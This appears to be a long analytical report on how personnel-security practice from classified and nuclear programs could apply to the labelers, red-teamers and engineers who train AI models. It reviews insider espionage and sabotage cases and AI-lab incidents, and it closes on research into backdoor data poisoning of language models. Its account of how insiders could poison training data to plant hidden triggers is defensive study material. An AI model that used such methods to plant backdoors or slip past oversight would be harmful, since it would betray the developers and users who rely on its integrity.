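# What Personnel Security from Classified Programs Would Mean for the People Who Train AI

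## Who trains AI models, and how classified programs guard against insiders

Personnel security is the measures an organization takes to reduce the harm its own people can do. It includes checks before someone gets access, monitoring afterwards, limits on what each person may see, and rules that require two people for the most dangerous acts. Governments developed these measures for classified programs and have applied them for decades to soldiers, officials and contractors. Companies that build large AI models now have a similar problem. Thousands of people need some authorized access to a model to make it, and some of them have enough access to steal it or change how it behaves. How much of the government's practice would work for these companies?

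An insider is anyone with authorized access, and a malicious insider uses that access to steal, leak or sabotage. Some writers use the term more narrowly. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, an essay on human and AI insiders, Martin and Mercer (2025) reserve it for someone who betrays trust in potentially harmful ways. The broader definition suits AI training better because the controls apply to everyone involved, and nearly all of them are presumably honest.

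### Who does what in training

AI training labor, the people whose work shapes a model, consists of labelers, red-teamers, and the engineers and researchers who build and run the training. The three groups become involved at different stages.

Training starts with collecting data. Anthropic's system card (the technical document that accompanies a release) for two of its 2026 models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes a mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. The company gathers the web pages with its own crawler, then removes duplicates and filters the data. A lab's own engineers do most of this work, and they can read and change data in bulk. In the first long phase, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text. This produces a set of weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone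 who copies them has the model.

After pretraining, a model can continue text but is not very good at answering questions, so developers train it further in a second phase called post-training. People write demonstrations, each a request with a good answer, and the model learns to imitate them. People also rank several answers to the same request. In the standard method, engineers train a second model to predict those rankings, then adjust the first model toward answers that the second scores highly. For work with checkable results, such as computer code, people write tasks along with tests or marking guides, and engineers adjust the model toward answers that score well on them.

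Labelers write, rank, correct or grade these examples, usually through a contractor or an online platform. Anthropic says it finds them through "data work platforms" and has them choose between answers, evaluate safety and do adversarial testing. An earlier system card, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, also lists data from Claude users who had opted in, so a little of the training data is written by people no employer vets. Martin and Mercer describe the staff who fine-tune models as mostly poorly paid gig workers "whose ethical values are largely unknown". This matters more for labelers than for most employees, whose values may also be unknown, because labelers' judgments go straight into the product.

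Even a labeler who only writes a request and compares two answers on a web page is using a model, and that model may be running without the public version's safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), an account of the company's own risk report, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had this access, and the vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with the model. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had screened them. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging.

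Anthropic later used one of its models to check every human message from the period, and staff read a selection of the flagged transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse. That is fairly reassuring about those eleven months but less so about the screening, because the company conceded that a threat actor could probably have got hired at one of its vendors before April 2026. In a separate incident, a few contractors at labeling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential for calling models directly. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. Nobody took model weights in either case.

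Red-teamers probe a model for dangerous knowledge or behavior, before or after its release. They include lab staff, outside specialists, and crowd workers on the same platforms as the labelers. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used panels of biology and chemistry experts as well as non-experts. They generally had web search, research tools, and an earlier "helpful-only" version of the model without safeguards, because testers learn little about what a model can do when it refuses their requests. So a red-teamer may need to talk to the most dangerous version of a model, but has no obvious need for its weights or training data.

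Engineers add safeguards around the model at release. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable is the public version, and Mythos relaxes some safeguards for people and organizations that Anthropic has vetted. An engineer who can reconfigure the safeguards therefore has a good deal of power over what the public can get from the model, without changing the weights.

The table below gives the usual pattern of access. Labs will differ, and the last row covers people whose access varies a great deal.

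| | Read data | Write data | Query unreleased models | Reach weights or training code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelers | Only the items assigned to them | Yes, this is the job | Often, through a platform | No |
| Red-teamers | Rarely | Sometimes, if their transcripts go back into training | Yes, often without safeguards | Not normally |
| Engineers and researchers | Yes, in bulk | Yes, in bulk, including the filters | Yes | Training code commonly, weights in fewer cases |

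Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) proposes tying the vetting of foreign employees at American labs to columns much like these. Most staff would get only basic screening. People who query unreleased models or run weapons and cyber evaluations would get a closer review, and the few who could move raw weights or disable safeguards would get the most rigorous one. The proposal does not cover contractors, but if the same logic applied to them, red-teamers and many labelers would fall in the middle tier, where the review would be much stricter than the vendor screening that Anthropic found inadequate.

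### Where the American system came from

The US personnel security system dates from the years after the Second World War. According to the Moynihan Commission's *Personnel Security*, it supported the classification of secrets and the Truman and Eisenhower administrations' investigations of officials' loyalty. The push to study whether the system worked came much later, from the case of John Walker, a Navy radioman who handled cipher material and spied for 20 years before his arrest in 1985. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) reports that ten other Americans were under arrest for espionage by the end of that year.

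In June 1985 the Secretary of Defense appointed the DoD Security Review Commission, led by retired general Richard Stilwell, to find the weaknesses. Its report, *Keeping the Nation's Secrets* (1985), came out that November with 63 recommendations. The commissioners judged the Defense Department's program "reasonably effective" overall but found fault with most of its parts. Almost four million people handled classified information, and many of them did not need to. In 1984 the department had refused only 2.5 percent of initial clearances for its own people and 0.2 percent for contractors. Hardly anyone had done research on any of this, and the commissioners could not find, for instance, an adequate analysis linking the usual grounds for refusing a clearance, such as heavy drinking, to the likelihood that someone would give away secrets.

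They wanted an existing training body, the Defense Security Institute, to coordinate new research. Instead, in 1986 the department founded a separate center in Monterey, California, called the Defense Personnel Security Research Center, or PERSEREC. According to PERSEREC's *History*, its staff drafted the first guidelines for clearance decisions to apply across the federal government, which the President approved in 1997. They also tracked espionage cases involving Americans, going back to 1947, and worked on automated checks of people who already held clearances. PERSEREC closed on October 1, 2024, according to the Office of People Analytics' *Personnel Security*. The research gap it was meant to fill remains. Martin and Mercer still describe personnel security as an immature discipline in which many customs have only limited evidence behind them. An AI lab that adopted these customs would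 be relying more on experience than on tested knowledge.

### The four controls

Vetting takes place before a person is given access. Applicants for government access fill in a personal history, which investigators check against records. For the higher levels, investigators also interview people about the applicant. An official then weighs the findings and decides whether to grant access, a step known as adjudication. A decision to grant it is called a security clearance, and it allows the person to receive classified information of a certain level. In 1985 the investigation for Top Secret took 90 days on average, and the records check for Secret took 60. A school vets on a smaller scale when it calls a teacher's former employers and looks for a criminal record. In both cases, vetting can find only what has already happened.

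Continuous vetting means running repeated, automated checks on people who already have access, much as a delivery company might get an alert when one of its drivers loses a license. The DoD Security Review Commission thought the likelier threat was someone whom a foreign service recruits after clearance, and Martin and Mercer likewise write that most known insiders turn after joining. Yet in 1985 the government relied on reinvestigations that were due every five years, and investigators were completing only about 27,000 a year for some 700,000 people. At that rate, a single round would have taken about 26 years. Automation makes more frequent checks affordable, but it also means that the employer, or the state, keeps looking into people's lives for as long as they hold the job.

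Compartmentalization means dividing information so that each person gets only what their job requires, whatever their clearance. Classified programs call this rule "need to know", and it is apparently hard to keep. The commission found that the Defense Department generally did not enforce it. Offices sent documents to anyone who had expressed an interest in the subject, and once a name was on a distribution list, it tended to stay there.

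Two-person control requires two authorized people for a sensitive act, each able to detect if the other does something wrong. Hospitals similarly have two nurses check the dose of a dangerous drug before one of them gives it. The best-known case is nuclear weapons. Launching a missile from an American silo takes two keys, set too far apart for one person to turn both in time, as The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* explains. The Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* defines the aim as ensuring that "no lone individual has unrestricted access" to a nuclear explosive or other crucial asset.

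The two-person rule in the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* requires both people to know the task well enough to spot an incorrect or unauthorized step. Both must also have passed a reliability program, which involves a clearance, a medical evaluation and an interview beforehand, and periodic evaluation afterward. For Top Secret material in general, the Stilwell commission recommended a much weaker rule, that employees should not work alone in areas where it was used or stored. That rule is cheaper and would probably deter someone who meant to walk out with a document, but it would do little to stop a wrong act that a colleague nearby did not understand.

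### Theft and sabotage

This difference matters because insiders can damage a model in two ways. Theft means copying the weights, training data or methods, and it requires only the ability to read them. The original keeps working, so the owner may not notice, and the stolen copy can't be recovered. Sabotage means changing the model or its safeguards, which requires the ability to write. One form is data poisoning, which means adding examples to the training data so that the model learns something its makers did not intend. The owner still has the damaged model and can in principle repair it, but only after noticing the damage. That may be difficult, because a labeler who ranks the worse answer first could as easily be tired as hostile.

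Some misuse falls between theft and tampering. The contractors who got hold of an API key used a model without permission, but they took no weights and altered nothing. If the model has dangerous knowledge, this kind of misuse is probably closer to theft, because the person leaves with the model's answers.

The four controls do not protect equally against theft and sabotage. Compartmentalization is strong against theft, because a labeler who cannot reach the weights cannot copy them. It is weaker against sabotage, because the labeler's job is to write data, and compartments can only cap the share of the data that one person affects. Two-person control depends heavily on how easy the wrong act is to recognize. Copying weights to an outside machine is conspicuous if anyone is watching, but a harmful change to training code can look like an ordinary one, so the second person needs real expertise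 and the time to use it.

Vetting and continuous vetting apply to the person, so they ought to help against both spies and saboteurs. But many of the questions were designed to find spies. The contacts review that Just Security recommends, borrowed from arms-export rules, looks for regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business or financial ties there. A saboteur acting on a grievance, with no foreign ties, could pass it easily.

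The Stilwell commission focused almost entirely on keeping secrets from getting out, which is also the purpose of clearances. The nuclear programs are the closer precedent for sabotage, since the Department of Defense lists theft and sabotage as separate threats and has rules for both. These programs also require much more of their workers than a clearance does, and certainly more than any labeling vendor requires of the people it signs up.

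## What the record of espionage and sabotage shows

Most public knowledge of malicious insiders comes from a few collections of cases that researchers assembled from court papers, press reports and sometimes investigators' files. The collections on espionage are fairly large, but the ones on sabotage are small. Sabotage cases are more relevant to AI training, because labelers can alter a model's training data but can't normally reach its weights.

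### Americans who spied

The largest collection is PERSEREC's file on Americans who committed espionage or closely related crimes, which Herbig used for her 2017 study of 209 people. Courts had convicted most of them, but she also counted people who defected, died or pleaded guilty to a lesser offense if the evidence was clear. She grouped them by when they started, and the 67 who started in 1990 or later are the best guide to present conditions.

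| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Held no clearance when they began | 18% | 28% | 43% |
| Worked for a government contractor | 12% | 11% | 21% |
| Volunteered | 51% | 64% | 59% |
| Succeeded in passing information | 91% | 61% | 72% |
| Spied for five years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |
| Had money among their motives | 60% | 78% | 55% |

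Herbig's summary gives a lower figure for money, 28 percent for the recent group, but that is a share of the 134 motives her coders recorded, and most people had more than one. Counted by person, 37 of the 67 had money among their motives, and it was the only or main motive for 25 of them. Divided loyalties, meaning a commitment to another country or cause, were the only or main motive for 24 people. Of the 50 people for whom Herbig had payment details, 34 were paid nothing, in many cases because investigators reached them first.

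Most of these people were volunteers who went looking for a buyer. Foreign intelligence services recruited only 16, and friends or relatives drew in another 11. A security program aimed mainly at foreign recruiters would therefore address about a quarter of the cases, although some of the volunteers also had foreign ties that a check might have found.

The share of contractors roughly doubled after 1990. Herbig thinks this is likely because the government hired more contractors after the September 11 attacks, so the increase is weak evidence that contractors are less trustworthy than staff.

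The most important figure for AI companies seems to be the 43 percent who held no clearance. Herbig found 62 such people in the whole file. Their most common method, used by 21 of them, was to work with an accomplice who had access. Gwendolyn Myers, who worked at a bookstore and a bank, spied for Cuba for three decades with her husband, a State Department analyst. He memorized material or took notes at work, and she transcribed them at home. She sometimes delivered papers by swapping shopping carts with a Cuban agent in a supermarket.

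Ten people relied on memory. Robert Hoffman, a retired Navy submarine specialist, wrote down what he remembered and left it on thumb drives in a hollow tree for FBI agents posing as Russians. Five people stole classified papers. One of them, Randy Jeffries, was a messenger at a firm that transcribed testimony for Congress and federal agencies. Two months into this low-paid job, he took home a stack of classified pages he was supposed to destroy and called the Soviet military office.

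Sixteen people passed information that wasn't classified. Passing it can still lead to a conviction if the person is secretly acting for a foreign government. Another five passed material that was unclassified but restricted, mostly under export law. John Reece Roth, a physics professor, got four years in prison after he ignored warnings that it was illegal to let graduate students from China and Iran work on an Air Force drone project.

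Since 1990 these last two groups have made up 16 of the 29 uncleared offenders. Only four of the 29 had an accomplice with current access. Six more had once had access themselves and drew on their memories or on papers they had kept. So most of the 43 percent were not outsiders who got past the clearance system. Part of the increase also comes from the file taking in more leaks, export violations and foreign-agent cases over time, while classic espionage fell from 94 percent of the earliest group of offenders to 78 percent of the latest. This shouldn't reassure an AI company much, because little of its material is classified and it has plenty that a foreign government or a competitor would want.

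Herbig calls the decline in long spying careers heartening. Part of the decline may be an illusion, because the data end in 2015 and so cannot include anyone who began in 2008 and went undetected for ten years. Spies who started earlier have had decades to come to light. Cuba recruited Marta Velazquez in 1983, she worked for a series of US agencies, and the public learned of her spying only in 2013.

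### Employees who took Defense Department material

Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues (2019), in *The Resource Exfiltration Project*, looked for people who had removed Defense Department material without permission, whether or not they passed it to anyone. They found 83 who were arrested after November 1985 and had pleaded guilty or been convicted by the end of 2017. Two researchers separately coded every case on 392 variables, and a third settled any remaining disagreements. The project grew out of PERSEREC's espionage research and probably includes many of the same people, so where it agrees with Herbig, it adds little independent confirmation.

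Only nine of the 83 appear to have sought a particular job in order to take material. Even nine may slightly overcount infiltrators, because the category also included people who turned down promotions to keep the access they had. Jaros and colleagues found no evidence of such a plan for the other 74, and concluded that the overwhelming majority turned after joining. This fits what Martin and Mercer say about known insiders in general. If that conclusion is right, even a perfect background check at hiring would have stopped few of these people.

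The finding may not carry over to labelers. Defense employees with clearances are investigated and often stay for years, so infiltration is difficult and employees have a long time in which they might turn against their employer. A labeler may work on a project for a few weeks after light screening. Someone who wants to reach a model through that kind of work would probably find it easy to get hired.

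The thieves' methods were mostly crude. Of the 45 people whose method was recorded, 17 carried material out in a bag, briefcase or other container, and seven hid it on their bodies. Ten used email or fax, and ten memorized it. Brian Regan took more than 20,000 pages out in his gym bag. In the 23 cases where the researchers could compare a person's clearance with the material, nobody took anything classified above their own level. People stole what their jobs already let them see, which is a good argument for limiting each job's access.

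The project also partly answers a question that the Stilwell commission could not settle in 1985, which was whether the usual grounds for refusing a clearance have much to do with betrayal. Money was the most common motive, but only 21 of the 83 people had shown any of the financial problems that count against an applicant. Jaros and colleagues took this to mean that greed was a bigger factor than debt. Twelve of the 83 had a record of alcohol problems, and twelve had a record of drug involvement. All 83 had broken the rules on handling protected information, but breaking those rules is nearly the same thing as the crime, and by the time they did so it was usually too late to prevent anything.

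Signs from the workplace looked more useful. Twenty people had suffered a setback at work that contributed to their decision, such as a demotion, a revoked clearance or a refused request for leave. Twenty-one had talked about what they were doing to someone other than an accomplice or handler, usually a friend or colleague. In 32 cases somebody noticed worrying behavior before the arrest, and in 23 of those somebody reported it. These numbers could be too low, because reporters and investigators often leave such details out, or too high, because people who have just learned that a colleague was a spy may remember him as stranger than he seemed at the time.

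### Sabotage of computer systems

The main research on saboteurs comes from Carnegie Mellon University's CERT program, which studies computer security. *Comparing Insider IT Sabotage and Espionage* (Band, Cappelli and colleagues, 2006) combined CERT's cases with PERSEREC's, using 30 cases of computer sabotage and nine of espionage. It modeled each crime as a set of feedback loops, in which one event makes another more or less likely and that in turn affects the first.

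In one loop, an employee under stress quarrels with colleagues or breaks a rule. The employer punishes him, which adds to his stress, and he behaves worse. Another loop can start when nobody notices the first violation. The employee benefits from it, becomes less afraid of the consequences, and goes further. So an employer can make things worse by punishing clumsily or by doing nothing.

In one case, a database administrator at a US government agency started well, earning letters of commendation and a place in an executive training program. Her work declined after she was diagnosed with depression, and she complained that male coworkers were overriding her technical decisions. Human resources took no action, and her supervisor demoted her. She filed a discrimination complaint and left for another job. When she learned that the complaint had failed, she logged in to the agency's database remotely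 and deleted critical data. The agency was having trouble with its backups, and 115 employees spent 1,800 hours restoring the data.

Band and colleagues expected espionage and sabotage to look quite different and were surprised by how much their models of the two crimes had in common. Stressful events preceded most cases of both, and employers had often missed or ignored earlier violations. But saboteurs were mostly angry, often with a supervisor, while spies more often needed money and had outside handlers who kept them spying. Only one of the saboteurs had active help from outsiders, so a check on foreign contacts would have been of little use against the rest.

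The *Insider Threat Study* (2005), by the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon, found that most saboteurs were former employees who had held technical jobs. Closing people's accounts on the day they leave is cheap and doesn't invade their privacy. For a labeling vendor with high turnover, it may do more good than adding another question to the application form.

The models should be treated with some caution. Band and colleagues chose the 30 sabotage cases because the files had enough detail, and PERSEREC picked the nine spies because they had used computers. Band and colleagues reported that every insider they had data on showed "personal predispositions" to such crimes, but they had usable data for only 60 percent of the saboteurs. The category also covers mental illness, personality problems, poor social skills and past trouble with rules, so many honest engineers would presumably fit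 it. The researchers called the models descriptive and asked for data on how common these traits are among employees who do no harm.

Britain's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, a government body that advised companies on security, briefly summarized its own cases in *Insider misuse of IT systems* (2013). The paper gives examples but no counts. In one example, Vitek Boden tampered with the sewage controls of an Australian council that had refused him a job, spilling 800,000 liters of raw sewage into parks and rivers. In another, which is closer to AI training, a programmer who thought his work went unrewarded changed a couple of lines in the software that handled his company's finances. The software crashed, and the company lost a substantial amount of money. Nobody had noticed the change because altering that code was part of his job.

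Anyone who writes training data is in the same position. CPNI found that monitoring often made it possible to identify the person responsible afterwards, but did not detect the preparations. The programmer's software crashed, whereas a model with a few thousand bad examples in its training data may keep working well enough that nobody looks for a culprit.

### Sabotage at nuclear plants

Nuclear plants have rules against sabotage that AI companies might copy, but few cases of sabotage there are publicly documented. In *A New Approach to Insider Threat Mitigation* (2020), Camp and Williams compared ten spies with seven insider cases at nuclear sites. They took the seven cases from the most thorough public account they knew of, and only two involved sabotage.

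The better documented of these took place at South Africa's Koeberg power station in 1982, before the plant had started operating. Rodney Wilkinson, a white South African, stole the plant's blueprints while working there as a temporary contractor. He took them to the African National Congress, which was fighting the apartheid government. The ANC encouraged him to attack the plant himself and trained him to do it. Wilkinson then got a second temporary job there, as a safety officer. He used wine decanters to smuggle in mines, carried the mines into the reactor room through the ventilation system, and set their fuses to a 24-hour delay. According to *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014), he placed explosives directly on the steel head of the reactor's pressure vessel.

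Camp and Williams note that nobody had given Wilkinson a background check and that colleagues did not report his drunkenness on site. It is hard to say whether a check would have turned up his politics. His return may be more useful to consider, since he turned while he was an ordinary worker on his first contract and came back for a second as an infiltrator whom the plant already knew. A company that relies on temporary workers often rehires people and probably looks less closely the second time.

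In the other sabotage case, at the Doel 4 reactor in Belgium, somebody opened an emergency oil drain valve and hid the fact. Investigators have never identified who did it. In 2012, while the San Onofre plant in California was shut down, engine coolant turned up in the oil system of a diesel generator there. The generator would have failed if the plant had lost outside power and needed it. The company told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the US regulator, that it had found "evidence of potential tampering". Bunn and Sagan treat it as apparent insider sabotage but name no culprit.

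They also cite an older study by the commission, which they knew from a 1983 newspaper report. It counted 32 "possibly deliberate damaging acts" at 24 reactors and reactor construction sites from 1974 to 1980, or between four and five a year, and attributed most of them to insiders. Some of these acts may not have been deliberate, and construction sites have plenty of disputes unrelated to terrorism. Even so, sabotage seems to have been a fairly regular problem in an industry that takes security seriously.

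Bunn and Sagan think many such incidents were messages to management, and that the people responsible did not want to release radioactivity. This is reassuring about nuclear plants, but it makes the record less useful for judging the risk to AI training, because people who send a message want the damage to be noticed. The record contains almost no evidence about people who would want to hide it, such as someone poisoning a model's training data for a foreign government.

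### Screening and overconfidence

Bunn and Sagan's guide for nuclear managers draws ten lessons from banks, armies, spy agencies and bodyguards as well as nuclear sites. The first is that organizations with carefully selected staff tend to believe that insider threats happen elsewhere. After Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister, ordered an assault on Sikh separatists in 1984, her security service prepared for attackers from outside. Officials suggested moving Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter, but she refused for political reasons. Two of these bodyguards, including a longtime favorite of hers, killed her that October.

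Bunn and Sagan conclude from Indira Gandhi's assassination that leaders shouldn't overrule security professionals for political reasons. The case is harder than they acknowledge, because the proposal to remove her Sikh guards would have treated every one of them as a suspect for his religion, and most presumably would never have harmed her. AI companies face a similar choice about foreign employees, and such a rule isn't justified just because it would have prevented one assassination.

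They are equally doubtful about background checks. Checks miss things, and people who were honest when they joined can change. Leonid Smirnov had worked for years at a Russian nuclear institute before he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992, a little at a time. According to Camp and Williams, he wanted the money for a stove and a refrigerator. Honest people can also be threatened. Opening the vault at the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland required two managers, so in 2004 thieves took both managers' families hostage and stole £26 million. Prosecutors later charged one manager with taking part, but a court acquitted him.

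Other controls fail too, often because insiders know how they work. Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Moscow, searched the bureau's own database for his name to see whether anyone was investigating him. On a visit to a Russian nuclear institute, Bunn learned that staff switched off the more sensitive of two radiation detectors every Thursday because work next door set it off, so everyone there knew which day a theft was least likely to be detected. Researchers tested 120 types of tamper-evident seal and defeated all of them, in about five minutes on average.

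Some insiders do damage with intentions they consider good. Oleg Savchuk allegedly put a virus into the control system of the Ignalina nuclear plant in Lithuania to show that its security was poor, and in the hope of a reward. The case is relevant to red-teamers, whose job is also to break things to show that they can be broken. It suggests that a company should write down exactly what a tester may do, because a loyalty check would not catch someone who believes he is helping.

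None of this makes screening useless. Bunn and Sagan recommend screening and monitoring, along with other protections that still work when a trusted person becomes a threat. Their evidence also overrepresents failures, because they set out to collect them. When screening succeeds, an unsuitable applicant is turned away and there is no case to collect.

### What the cases leave out

All of these studies include only people who were caught, and nobody knows how many other insiders went undetected. In the exfiltration project, 28 of the 83 had dealt with an undercover agent or informant. Such operations catch people who approach a foreign embassy or advertise for a buyer, but are much less likely to catch someone who keeps quiet and deals with one careful handler. Smirnov's institute didn't know that any uranium was missing, and police arrested him by chance in a case involving stolen batteries.

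Comparison groups are also missing. Bunn and Sagan cite a later Carnegie Mellon study in which 97 percent of computer saboteurs had worried a supervisor or coworker beforehand, and 92 percent of the attacks followed a setback at work. How well these signs predict sabotage depends on how common they are among other employees. If one honest employee in three has also worried a colleague at some point, worrying behavior raises the odds of sabotage only about threefold.

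Even a good warning sign can flag far more innocent people than saboteurs. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has 100,000 workers, that ten of them will commit sabotage this year, and that 10,000 will be fired, demoted or involved in a dispute. If 92 percent of the saboteurs come from those 10,000, the company can narrow its search to a tenth of its workforce and still find about nine of the ten. It would also be watching about 9,990 people who were not going to commit sabotage. Many of them would already feel badly treated, and if the feedback loops that Band and colleagues describe are right, heavy-handed surveillance could lead a few of them to commit it.

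The evidence is also mostly American and mostly from government. Jaros and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to private companies. The British and nuclear cases add some variety, but nobody chose them to be representative. No comparable collection exists for labelers in other countries who work through a vendor for a company they may never deal with directly.

It is also unclear whether the pattern has held. Herbig's cases end in 2015 and those of Jaros and colleagues in 2017, before AI companies had much that a state would want to steal. *Countering Insider Theft of National Security Technology* (2025), from INSA, an American association of intelligence professionals and contractors, warns that thieves are aggressively targeting employees, contractors, foreign visa holders and academics who work on AI. The warning is plausible, but it is not a count of cases.

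Better evidence would require companies to share what goes wrong. Bunn and Sagan noted that nuclear operators routinely exchanged reports on accidents and near misses but not on security incidents, and urged the industry to start sharing those too. AI companies could exchange reports like Anthropic's disclosure that its contractors had misused an API key, including the embarrassing parts.

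## What an insider could steal or alter in AI training

Most of the insiders in the espionage and sabotage collections took papers or damaged ordinary computer systems. *Threat Model*, part of a proposed standard for protecting AI labs from the most capable states, lists other targets at AI companies: the models themselves, research and software that would help someone build comparable ones, inputs that an attacker could poison, and outputs that a rival could use to reverse engineer a model. The public evidence about these targets is uneven. One theft of AI hardware and software designs went through a full criminal trial, but the best-known accusation of sabotage remains unproven, and much of the evidence on poisoned inputs comes from experiments on fairly small models.

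### The theft at Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019 and worked on software that helps AI chips run efficiently in its data centers. When prosecutors charged him, Google called him a junior employee, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024). Even so, his job gave him authorized access to confidential information about the hardware, the software platform and the models they supported.

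The first indictment, the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), alleges that he used that access to upload confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account, starting on May 21, 2022. Prosecutors said he copied the text into a notes app on his work laptop and saved the notes as PDFs, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Around June, a Chinese startup offered to make him its chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. By the following May, he had founded Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which proposed to build software for managing AI supercomputers. The indictment also alleges that he did not tell Google about the job offer or his company.

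Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files in the case against a former Google engineer. They raised the number to more than 1,000 in 2025, according to the US Department of Justice, and at trial they cited more than 2,000 pages. The department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists designs for Google's own AI chips (TPUs), details of its systems built on graphics chips (GPUs), a custom network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. These trade secrets would help a competitor build a data center for training models, but they did not include model weights, so the competitor would not get a trained model.

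Google already had many of the controls that a security consultant would recommend. It had badge readers and cameras at its doors and logged file transfers. Software and human analysts looked for suspicious patterns, such as an employee who badged in at one place and logged in from another. Google also restricted the trade secrets to employees whose work related to them. Ding worked on software for GPUs, yet the files included specifications for two generations of TPUs. He may have needed them, but Google may also have given too many employees access.

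Google first caught Ding over a new batch of files he uploaded on December 2, 2023. He told an investigator that he wanted them as evidence of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted every copy. He did not mention the earlier uploads. Around December 29, Google learned that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It seems the company searched his network history and found the earlier uploads only after that. By then, 19 months had passed since the first upload, and Ding had resigned and held a one-way ticket to Beijing for January 7. Camera footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on days when he was in China.

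Google's logs had recorded the theft, but nobody looked at them closely until a conference in Beijing made the company suspicious. A search three weeks earlier, when Ding signed his statement, would presumably have found the same uploads. Vetting at hiring would have found nothing, because he took nothing in his first three years at the company.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires that the thief know or intend that a foreign government will benefit. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reported that his lawyers had argued he never used the files, passed them on or tried to sell them. In June Judge Vince Chhabria found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses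 bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

In August the judge threw out all seven espionage counts against Ding and let the theft counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He saw no sign at trial that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the Chinese government, or that Ding meant to give secrets to anyone who did, as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). On September 1 he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, as Miller reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026).

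Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that the sanctions covered five entities.

After the August ruling, people should stop citing the case as an example of Chinese state espionage, as they often do. It looks more like theft by an employee who wanted to start a business. A review of foreign contacts might still have caught Ding in late 2022, because he had business interests in China and spent five months there. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in the ruling, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Google still didn't notice it for 19 months, so a more careful theft could probably go undetected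 for longer.

A rule based on nationality can miss insiders, as a comparable case from outside AI shows. Chenguang Gong, an engineer at a Southern California company, transferred more than 3,600 files, according to the US Department of Justice. The stolen technology included systems for detecting nuclear missile launches. He pleaded guilty to one count of theft and was sentenced to 46 months in prison, nearly four times Ding's sentence. Gong was a citizen of both the United States and China, so he would not have counted as a foreign person under US export law.

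### The dispute at ByteDance

In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern that August for interfering with AI training. According to a dramatic account in Chinese social media posts, summarized by Fortune (2024), the intern planted malicious code in a cluster of AI chips, caused up to $10 million in damage, and sat through meetings about the problem "pretending to be clueless".

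ByteDance's account is narrower. It sued the intern, a doctoral student, and alleged that he had tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources. According to TechNode (2024), the company said the tampering disrupted a research project in its commercial technology team but did not affect official projects or other business. It asked a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), expenses and a public apology. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that ByteDance considered the rumors about its losses exaggerated, and that the intern had not responded to requests for comment. No ruling seems to be public, so these are still only ByteDance's claims.

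If ByteDance is right, the intern resembles the angry saboteurs that Band and colleagues described, and most background checks would have missed him. The alleged harm was also fairly limited. Someone who makes training runs fail wastes chips and researchers' time, but the company can fix the code and train again. Training runs fail for innocent reasons too, which may be why tampering could go on for two months.

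An insider who wants to use training to change how a model behaves, rather than just delay it, needs the training to succeed. Some staff can change a chatbot's behavior without training by editing its standing instructions, as someone did without authorization to xAI's Grok in 2025. A labeler doesn't have that access and would have to influence the model through its training data.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

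Researchers have studied backdoors more than any other form of data poisoning. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase, and then does something its makers did not intend. Ordinary tests can miss the backdoor because they are unlikely to include the trigger.

Earlier experiments usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, for instance 0.1 percent. This made large models look fairly safe, because they train on so much text that most attackers could not plausibly supply even a tiny percentage of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

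The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, or weights. Larger models got proportionally more clean text, about 20 tokens per parameter, where a token is a word or part of a word. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. They also tried the two smaller sizes with half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in total.

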